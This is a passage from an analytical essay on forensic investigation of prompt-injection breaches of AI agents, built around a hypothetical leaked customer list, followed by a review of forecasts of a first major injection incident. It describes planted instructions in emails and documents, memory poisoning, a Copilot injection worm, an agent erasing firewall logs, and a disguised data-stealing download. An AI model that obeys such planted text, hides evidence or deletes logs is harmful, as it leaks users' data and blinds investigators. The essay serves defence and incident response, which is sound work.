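The mail service's log would show only a permitted email, whether the assistant had obeyed planted text, misunderstood Dana or done what she asked. But a thief using a stolen token from outside the supplier's servers would probably connect from an unfamiliar internet address, as the Drift thieves did.

The cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US warned about this problem in joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026). In one scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its payments, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs "appear legitimate", which delays detection.

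Giving the assistant its own account would help a little. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report about a compromised agent should contain. They recommend recording the identity behind each tool call, including whether the agent was using a person's permissions or its own. Such a record would distinguish what Dana did in her mail program from what her assistant did, but it would not show whether the assistant was following her instructions or a stranger's.

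### The text the model read

Even if the planted email is still in Dana's mailbox, the investigator has to show that the model read it before sending the list. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it disappears. The model's context is the second quickest to disappear, after the working memory of the chips that run the model. Unless somebody logs the context, it is usually lost when the request ends.

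How much an investigator can prove also depends on which records she can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and three parties investigate. The company that supplied the model can tie the behaviour to poisoned training data with high confidence. The financial firm, which has logs but no access to the model's internals, reaches a medium-confidence finding. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers reaches a low-confidence one. In Dana's case, the evidence would be split between the wholesaler, which has the email, and the assistant's maker, which has the record of what the model read, if anyone kept it.

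In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces left by OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline package installed. They ran it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. OpenClaw keeps a transcript of each conversation, which includes every tool call with its arguments and result. An email that the agent had opened with a tool should therefore be in the transcript. When a user deletes a conversation, OpenClaw renames the transcript file instead of erasing it.

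OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, and these were a useful source on which tools the model had available. It also doesn't save the full context it assembles for the model, which includes memory and settings files that the user or the agent may have changed since. Gruber and Hilgert did not test how long the surviving files last. OpenClaw is a favourable case for investigators because it stores its transcripts on the owner's machine. With an assistant that runs on a supplier's servers, the customer depends on what the supplier keeps and is willing to hand over.

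An attacker can also remove the planted text. The man who robbed Grok's wallet deleted his post, and the title used to attack Cline survived only because a public archive had copied it. No public archive copies private mailboxes. The sender of an email can't normally delete the recipient's copy, but if the assistant can delete mail, the planted text can include an instruction to delete the email. The owner of a web page can change its text at any time.

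The planted text may also be much older than the theft. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that enters an agent's long-term memory during a web search and influences an unrelated conversation weeks later, with nothing abnormal to detect either time. The paper presents this as a production incident but names no product or victim, so it is better treated as a possibility. However, Radware's ZombieAgent put an attacker's task into ChatGPT's memory. An investigator who saw only the conversation in which the customer list left the firm could miss an instruction saved to memory a month earlier.

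Logs of an agent's steps can also be too coarse to show where an attacker got in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) follows an analyst investigating a poisoning attack on GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent. The agent's log listed its steps but not the functions that carried them out. After the analyst used the log to narrow the search, 1,518 candidates remained in the source code, and checking them by hand took hours.

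### Replaying the attack

If the investigator finds a suspicious email, she can give it to the same assistant to see whether it repeats the action. A failed replay would prove little, because the same input doesn't always lead to the same action. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks, although they had held constant everything they could control. They explain that models choose their output partly at random, the context differs slightly from run to run, and outside services don't always return the same response.

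Suppose the email works on one attempt in 20. An investigator who replays it 20 times has about a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of seeing every attempt fail, and could then wrongly conclude that the email did not cause the breach.

Suppliers also update their models, sometimes without announcement, so a replay 90 days after the theft may test a different system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record of the model version and settings behind a given action. They consider this capability missing, so an investigator today usually has to trust the supplier's word about which version ran.

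A successful replay shows that the email could have made the assistant send the list. The evidence is stronger if the investigator also runs the test without the email. If the assistant sends the list in 10 of 20 runs with the email and in none of 20 runs without it, she has good evidence for the fourth item on her own list, at least for the current version of the assistant. She would still need to show that the real assistant had read the email on the day of the breach.

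### The assistant's own explanation

If Dana asks the assistant in a new conversation why it sent the list, it may have no record of the event but will still write a plausible answer. The doubtful claim that Morse code had also caused the theft from 14 wallets originally came from a reply by Bankr's bot.

The reasoning a model wrote at the time is better evidence, but it is incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert report that the makers of current leading models, such as Claude and Gemini, return a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version that the customer can't read. They found one Gemini model's summaries informative, but they also cite studies, some by model makers, in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. A planted instruction can also tell the assistant not to mention it, as the EchoLeak email did.

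The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of its technical standard for public agencies, calls for "auditable reasoning logs". These logs would be useful to the investigator as leads. If the assistant had written that it was following a request from the finance department, she could look for an email making that request. But the assistant's statement would not prove that the request had caused the action.

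### What Dana's firm would still have after 90 days

Suppose the mail service keeps its access log for six months but permanently removes deleted mail after 30 days, and the assistant's maker deletes conversations after 30 days. These periods are invented, and real ones depend on the product, the contract and the settings.

| Record | What it could settle | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service's access log | Whether the request came from an unfamiliar internet address, which would suggest a stolen token | Available |
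| The email that carried the list | What left the firm, when, and where it went | Available unless somebody deleted it |
| Older mail to or from the recipient | Whether an employee knew the recipient, or the assistant confused the address with a similar one | Available, except for deleted mail |
| The planted email, if there was one | Whether an outsider asked for the list | Available only if nobody deleted it |
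| Dana's request and any approval she gave | Whether she told the assistant to send the list | Gone |
| The text the model read and its tool calls | Whether the assistant read the planted email just before it sent the list | Gone |

The investigator's conclusion depends mostly on one email. If it is still in the mailbox, contains the recipient's address, and has routing data showing that it came from outside, she can be fairly confident of injection even without the assistant's records. But people often delete dull messages from strangers, so the email may be gone after 90 days. She should also search the raw source of the mail, because the instruction may be in white text that is invisible on the screen.

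Without that email, she can probably rule out a token used from another machine, but she can't tell which of the other three explanations is right. Dana will deny sending the list whether or not she did. The assistant could well have made a mistake on its own. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The article attributes this to how the agent pursued its user's request. Someone with only the gym's records could have mistaken it for an attack.

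If the firm had noticed the loss within the first month, all six records could have been available. Short retention periods most hinder investigations of attacks designed to go unnoticed, such as EchoLeak.

### Necessary link and root cause

Suppose the email did survive and the investigator accepts that it caused the theft. She might still report the root cause as "the assistant could send mail outside the firm without approval". Part (b) of the test for a major breach requires only that the injection was a necessary link, but investigators doing a root-cause analysis usually look for something the firm can change to prevent the next theft. The wholesaler can't stop strangers from sending emails, but it can restrict the sending tool.

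The theft required the planted email, the model following the email's instructions, the sending tool, the lack of an approval step, and the assistant's access to the customer list. The Five Eyes guidance recommends investigating incidents with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which looks for causes in how the parts of a system work together. This suits AI agents well, since each part may have worked as its maker intended. But someone counting the root causes named in incident reports could miss every injection. Cline's advisory, for example, names only the stolen token.

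When an employee types her password into a fake login page and an attacker uses it to steal a database, reports commonly name the phishing email as the cause. They do so although the theft may also have depended on a missing second login check and the employee having too much access. The email was the attacker's way in, which *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* calls the compromise entry point. By that convention, an injection that opened the way to a theft should count as its cause. Phishing is easier to establish than injection, though, because the employee may remember the message and can describe what she did.

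Removing one link to test whether it was necessary can mislead when the attacker has a spare. If he sends Dana two planted emails and either would have worked, removing one changes nothing, so strictly neither was necessary. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, addresses a similar trick, in which an attacker divides an act among several interchangeable agents so that no single one appears essential. The design looks for the smallest set of events that together made the difference, and gives each event a degree of responsibility instead of a yes or no. For part (b), it makes sense to treat all of one attacker's planted texts as a single link.

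### What better logs would fix

David C of the UK's NCSC advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. He adds that attackers will probably need several attempts to get an instruction right, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

The Five Eyes guidance recommends recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. It also recommends that agents have no write access to their logs and that a person approve any request to delete them. It illustrates the risk with a scenario in which a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because it has permission to.

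Pustozerova and colleagues want the agent's full context kept in tamper-proof storage, along with the origin of any outside data and a record of changes to the agent's memory. In *HANSARD*, the recording system labels the source of each piece of text, so a compromised agent cannot pass off a stranger's email as its user's request. If Dana's assistant had kept such records for long enough, the investigator would have the first three items on her list.

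None of this advice guarantees that the records will still exist when needed. The Five Eyes guidance sets no retention periods. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify entries for tool calls or memory changes. Six months may also be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest, and a small wholesaler's mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

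Full logs also have drawbacks. The Five Eyes guidance acknowledges that they can be very large and repetitive, which makes them hard to search. A complete log of Dana's assistant would contain a second copy of much of her mailbox, which a thief could steal. European privacy law also requires companies to limit the personal data they hold. A firm that deletes conversations after 30 days may be acting responsibly, even though it is deleting evidence that an investigator would later want.

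The attack could also continue during the investigation. An investigator with thousands of pages of logs to read may well give them to an AI model, which would then read the planted instruction. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit agents that write or analyse incident reports, for instance by making them disclose confidential information or hide it in the report.

Even with perfect logs, an investigator would have to infer the fourth item. The logs would make a replay much more informative, because she could give the model exactly what it had read, with and without the planted passage. She would still need the supplier to run the same version of the model. Some of these designs are also untested, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their procedure across a set of real investigations.

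## Forecasts of a first major incident and what they rest on

Security researchers have repeatedly predicted a first major incident caused by prompt injection, and so far the doubters have been right more often. Many of the remaining forecasts have deadlines years away or are too vague to check.

### The poll at ICLR 2025

In April 2025, at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Matthew Jagielski informally asked other AI security specialists what worst outcome they expected from prompt injection that year. *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (2025) lists 22 people he asked, 13 of them from Google DeepMind or the Swiss university ETH Zurich.

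Most expected malicious code or data theft. In the malicious code scenario, a coding agent reads a planted instruction and writes harmful code, which its user accepts. In the data theft scenario, an assistant gives away private data, much as Dana's did. Jagielski's headings give 12 people for malicious code and 11 for data theft, but the lists below them have 11 and 12 names, so he may have swapped the numbers. Five people expected injection to influence what the public buys or believes, three expected thefts by agents that control money, and one mentioned self-driving cars. Many gave more than one answer.

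Five people also argued that prompt injection would not be that bad in 2025, and two of them made checkable predictions. Juliette Pluto expected no story about an indirect injection in the wild to appear in two major publications, such as the New York Times and the Washington Post. Yiming Zhang guessed that the damage by the end of 2025 would be under $10 million.

Pluto was probably right. The best-known attacks of 2025 that used planted prompts were those on Amazon Q and Nx. In both, the attackers' software was already on the victim's machine, so neither was an indirect injection in the usual sense. Zhang was right as far as public evidence shows, though that evidence leaves out any damage victims didn't report. The only loss that year with a clear public link to injection seems to be the first theft from Grok's wallet, which was far below Zhang's figure.

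Zhang also described a possible attack on coding agents, in which someone copies a project whose README file contains hidden instructions to install a vulnerable package, and the agent installs it. The Cline compromise began in a similar way in January 2026, four weeks after the poll's deadline. Some participants had thought the risk to coding agents was overstated, because most agents work inside a single codebase that their users trust. Cline's agent worked inside one codebase, but it read issue titles, which the maintainers let anyone write.

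The prediction about influence most clearly came true, though it was the hardest to score. Website owners were already planting promotional instructions, and some companies were using "Ask AI" buttons for the same purpose. Nobody knows how many people these have swayed. John Kirchenbauer told Jagielski that such attacks would be very hard to detect as they happened, and he seems to have been right.

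Jagielski wanted to return to the question at the end of 2025 and asked readers to send him real-world examples. No follow-up seems to have appeared. His home page doesn't list one, but its news section stops in 2023, so that is weak evidence.

### A "Challenger disaster" for AI agents

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but because those flights had ended safely, managers had come to accept the damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In December 2025 Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI agents in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies let unreliable models take actions that matter, and check them less and less because usually nothing goes wrong. They then mistake the lack of a successful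 attack for good security.

There is some evidence that companies do behave like this. Willison (2025) pointed to Google's bug hunters page on Antigravity, its new coding tool. The page listed prompt injection attacks that could steal data or run an attacker's code as "known issues", so Google would not pay for reports of them. Google was working on fixes, but people were already using the tool.

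Other evidence is less clear. In August 2026 Anthropic made its automatic checker the default for most users of its coding agent, so they no longer approve each risky step themselves. The change may have made users safer, even though it looks like relaxed oversight, because few people in Anthropic's test had refused a dangerous command.

Rehberger's argument also has a weakness as a forecast. A year without a breach is equally consistent with companies having been lucky and with the products being safe enough. The essay explains how a disaster could happen, but not how likely one is in a given year.

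In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (8 January 2026), Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. As evidence, he said that he and many others let these agents do almost anything on their computers and feel a little safer each time nothing bad happens. The worst case he imagined was a worm, a planted instruction that infects a developer's machine and then adds itself to the software packages that developer publishes. He admitted that he had been predicting a headline-grabbing injection attack every six months and had been wrong every time. He repeated the "Challenger" prediction later in 2026, in an interview for Lenny's Newsletter's *An AI state of the union*.

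On 20 May, Willison described Google's new assistant Gemini Spark as a possible candidate for the disaster "that we still haven't seen". He had written about the Cline compromise in March, so he evidently didn't count it as that disaster. On 8 August he wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year". With a few weeks of 2026 left, no publicly known incident matches his prediction.

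A prompt injection worm has been demonstrated, but nobody has reported one spreading outside a test. In July 2026 Willison reported on work by Håkon Måløy, who hid instructions in a document that Microsoft's Copilot used as source material in Word. Copilot could copy the instructions into the new document, which could then infect others. Microsoft had 144 days to prepare a fix, but according to Willison no measure covered the whole class of attack. To keep spreading, such a worm would need people to keep reusing infected documents with Copilot.

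### Forecasts by agencies and analysts

In December 2025, David C of the NCSC warned that if developers build AI into most applications without designing for prompt injection, a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused may follow. This is sensible advice to developers, but the warning is conditional and gives no date, so no event could show it to be wrong.

Research and advisory companies give deadlines in their forecasts, and sometimes numbers. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI* (2024) covers an early forecast by Gartner, one of the largest of these companies. Gartner published another forecast in March (Gartner, 2026) and two more in April (Gartner, 2026). Forrester, a competitor, published its forecast in *Predictions 2026*. Insurance Journal's *Experian* (2026) reports a forecast by Experian, a credit-reporting company that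 also helps businesses respond to breaches.

| Made by | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, late 2024 | 25% of breaches at companies trace back to abuse of AI agents, by outsiders or insiders | 2028 |
| Forrester, October 2025 | An agentic AI deployment causes a public breach, and employees lose their jobs over it | 2026 |
| Experian, for 2026 | AI agents could overtake human error as the leading cause of data breaches | 2026 |
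| Gartner, March 2026 | Half of companies' incident-response work concerns custom-built AI applications | 2028 |
| Gartner, April 2026 | 25% of companies' generative AI applications have at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9% in 2025 | 2028 |
| Gartner, April 2026 | 15% of those applications have at least one major incident a year, up from 3% in 2025 | 2029 |

None of these forecasts is specifically about prompt injection. A breach through stolen Drift tokens could well count as "abuse of AI agents", and a coding agent that deletes a database could occupy an incident-response team for a week. Gartner comes closest in its April announcement, where it lists content injection among several threats to products built on MCP and advises companies to treat the combination that Willison calls the lethal trifecta as a "no-go zone".

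Gartner does not define "major" in that announcement, but its threshold must be much lower than the one used here. If companies had only 10,000 generative AI applications in 2025, 3% would be 300 major incidents in one year. The announcement gives no source for the 3% or for the growth to 15%. Gartner and Forrester sell advice to companies that worry about these risks, and they lose little if a forecast for 2029 fails, though that doesn't make their numbers wrong.

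Forrester's forecast has the nearest deadline. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026* (2025) described the predicted event as the first public breach to stem from agentic AI. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* (2025), the analyst Paddy Harrington reasons that agents without proper guardrails may sacrifice accuracy for speed, a concern about agents' own mistakes. Agents did cause public breaches in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and when agents using models from OpenAI and Anthropic opened Indian companies' records. The Hugging Face attack came from a test, not a product in use, and the published accounts of both cases don't mention the dismissals that Forrester also predicted. The forecast was about half right, but planted text didn't cause either breach.

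Experian used the word "could", and nobody has a reliable count of breaches by cause that would settle the matter either way.

One related forecasting market, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, is about when a leading model that anyone can download for free will reliably resist both jailbreaks and prompt injection, rather than about a breach. A copy from September 2025 shows odds of 22% by the start of 2026, 51% by the start of 2027 and 83% by the start of 2030. Traders had staked only small amounts of play money, so these odds reflect the opinions of a few people. The 51% now looks too high, because the market requires that no research papers show how to break the model, and attackers in Gray Swan's competition broke every model they faced.

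### Why many experts expect a breach

Experts worry more about prompt injection than the public record suggests they should. The security firm RockCyber notes in *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) that prompt injection has been first on OWASP's list of risks for three years but ranks twelfth in the public incident record. The experts may overrate the danger, or the record may miss most of the cases. Experts have four main reasons for expecting a large breach.

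The most basic reason for these forecasts is that nobody has a complete defence. In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". Rehberger's work that month supported this claim. He published a new report almost every day, covering at least ten products, most of them coding agents. Defences have improved since then, but the repeated attacks on Copilot and Agentforce show that a patched product can fall to a similar attack a few months later. This is strong evidence that a major breach is possible, but weaker evidence about when one will happen, because defences were also incomplete throughout 2025 and no major breach became public.

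People are also giving agents wider access. Google says Gemini Spark can connect to a user's Gmail, Calendar, Drive and several other Google services, which would put all three parts of the trifecta in one product unless Google restricts what can leave it. OpenClaw collected over 114,000 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, in about two months. I think this wider access is the best reason to expect a breach in the next few years, since an attacker can steal only what an agent can reach.

 

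Google expects prompt injection to grow in scale and sophistication as automation lowers the cost of attacks, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's April 2026 web scan. Cato's researchers have already used AI agents to write and test malicious emails, so the tools exist. But the attacks Google found were still crude. Criminals may have been slow to adopt better ones, or may have used them in private mailboxes, which a web scan would not cover.

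### The history of SQL injection

The fourth reason is that something similar happened with SQL injection. The security researcher Jeff Forristal documented it in 1998, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, by which time databases were a core part of many websites and few sites were protected. A decade of breaches then pushed developers towards safer defaults.

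The first very large thefts came about six years after Forristal's description. In September 2004 an attacker used SQL injection to get into CardSystems, an American payment processor, and exposed tens of millions of payment cards. The theft became public in June 2005, and the US Federal Trade Commission identified the method in February 2006. A larger theft at Heartland Payment Systems became public in January 2009, and that August prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez with using SQL injection to steal more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and other companies.

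Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. If it followed SQL injection's schedule, the first very large breach would come in late 2028, and the peak around 2034. In December 2026 prompt injection is about as old as SQL injection was in early 2003, when no theft on the scale of CardSystems had become public. By this comparison, the lack of a major breach so far is normal.

One earlier case is a poor basis for predicting when a major breach will happen, though. Companies adopt software faster now than they did in 1998, which could lead to a breach sooner. The wait could also be counted from a later date, because a model that only writes text can't steal much, and MCP appeared only in November 2024. The early record of SQL injection is also incomplete. California's law requiring companies to tell people about stolen data, the first such state law in the US, took effect in July 2003,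 so a large theft before then could easily have stayed secret.

The comparison with SQL injection is more useful for predicting what might happen after a first breach. SQL injection declined as more web developers used parameterised queries. Language models have no equivalent defence, so a wave of prompt injection breaches could last longer unless companies restrict what their agents can do.

### Why it might take longer

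Javier Rando, another participant in Jagielski's poll, expected attackers to find easier and more profitable methods than prompt injection. His forecast has held up well, since no prompt injection attack has come close to the Drift thefts. Even if companies protect their tokens better, attackers still have many other ordinary methods.

Rando also said that injection attacks are slow and give the attacker little sign of whether they are working. An attacker who emails Dana doesn't see what her assistant does with the message. If no bank details arrive, he can't tell whether the model refused, the host program blocked the sending tool, or Dana never asked for a summary, so he doesn't know what to change in the next email.

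The two clearest real attacks support Rando's argument, because in each the attacker had a way around slow feedback. Cline's settings were public, and the intruder seems to have copied an attack that Khan had already tested. Grok replied in public, so its attacker could see at once what it wrote. But anyone can subscribe to a common assistant and practise on their own account, as Radware did with ChatGPT. Slow feedback therefore protects a company's custom-built agent much better than it protects users of a mass-market product.

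Zhang expected little damage, reasoning that people wouldn't give agents enough access to do great harm if tricked. Nikola Jovanović added that keen individuals were at greater risk than large companies, because they would give agents free rein and overlook the danger. The known cases mostly fit his description, since they include thefts from a chatbot's cryptocurrency wallet and attacks on developers who installed Cline. Losses like these rarely add up to $10 million. Zhang's reasoning is weaker now than it was in 2025, because a Vercel employee has since used a work account to grant an AI office suite "Allow All" permissions, which led to harm without anyone tricking an agent.

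Models have also become harder to trick. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its newest models in its coding agent with the automatic checker on. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts across 72 attack scenarios succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.4%. But attempts in the same scenario probably tended to fail together, in which case attacks could still succeed in up to 4% of new scenarios.

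Willison wanted more independent confirmation and suggested an attack that he thought no checker could catch. In it, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download "model files" before running the tests, and the download program steals the user's data. The request looks ordinary, as did the installation that Khan asked Cline's agent to perform. Many companies also use older or cheaper models than the ones Anthropic tested. Better models should still delay a breach, because attackers must write more convincing text for each target.

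### What silence shows

The more likely it is that the public would have heard of a major breach, the more reassuring it is that none is publicly known.

Suppose Dana's investigator starts out thinking it 50% likely that a major breach through injection has already happened. Out of 100 equally likely histories, 50 include such a breach. If 30% of those breaches would have been publicly traced to injection by now, she can rule out 15 of the 50, because no such breach is publicly known. That leaves 35 histories with an unrecognised breach and 50 with none, so her estimate falls to 35 out of 85, or about 41%. If 90% would have been traced, only five histories with an unrecognised breach remain, and her estimate falls to five out of 55, or about 9%.

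All of these inputs are invented. The table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Her starting estimate | After silence, if the public would hear of 30% | If 60% | If 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 29% |

For the cause of a theft to become public, the theft has to become known, an investigator has to find the cause, and someone has to publish it. If these steps have plausible chances of nine in ten, two in three and one in two, the combined chance is 30%. To reach 90%, each step would have to succeed about 97% of the time, which is hard to believe given how few companies keep the text their agents read.

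An attack with more victims is more likely to be traced and disclosed. If an attack hit 100 companies and each had an independent 2% chance of tracing and disclosing it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. But companies using the same assistant depend on the same supplier's records, so they would often all succeed or all fail.

Many security firms inspect public software packages, and anyone can see a large cryptocurrency theft on a public ledger, so the absence of reports is fairly good evidence against a major attack of either kind. It is much weaker evidence against someone quietly copying mailboxes or customer records and never selling or publishing them.

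The lack of a known major incident is less reassuring for recent months than for earlier ones, because the cause of a breach can take a long time to become public. Seventeen months passed between the CardSystems theft and the regulator's public explanation of it. With a similar delay, the public wouldn't learn the cause of a theft in December 2026 until the spring of 2028. This weakens the reassurance considerably, because many of the agents with the widest access are the newest.

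The lack of medium-sized cases is more telling than the lack of a major one. The largest loss that a company has publicly blamed on injection is about $174,000, and $10 million is 57 times as much. In most kinds of theft, small cases greatly outnumber large ones, so if attackers were already using injection to steal tens of millions, there should also be several thefts of $1 million or $2 million. Each would give a victim or an investigator another chance to identify the method, but none has come to light.
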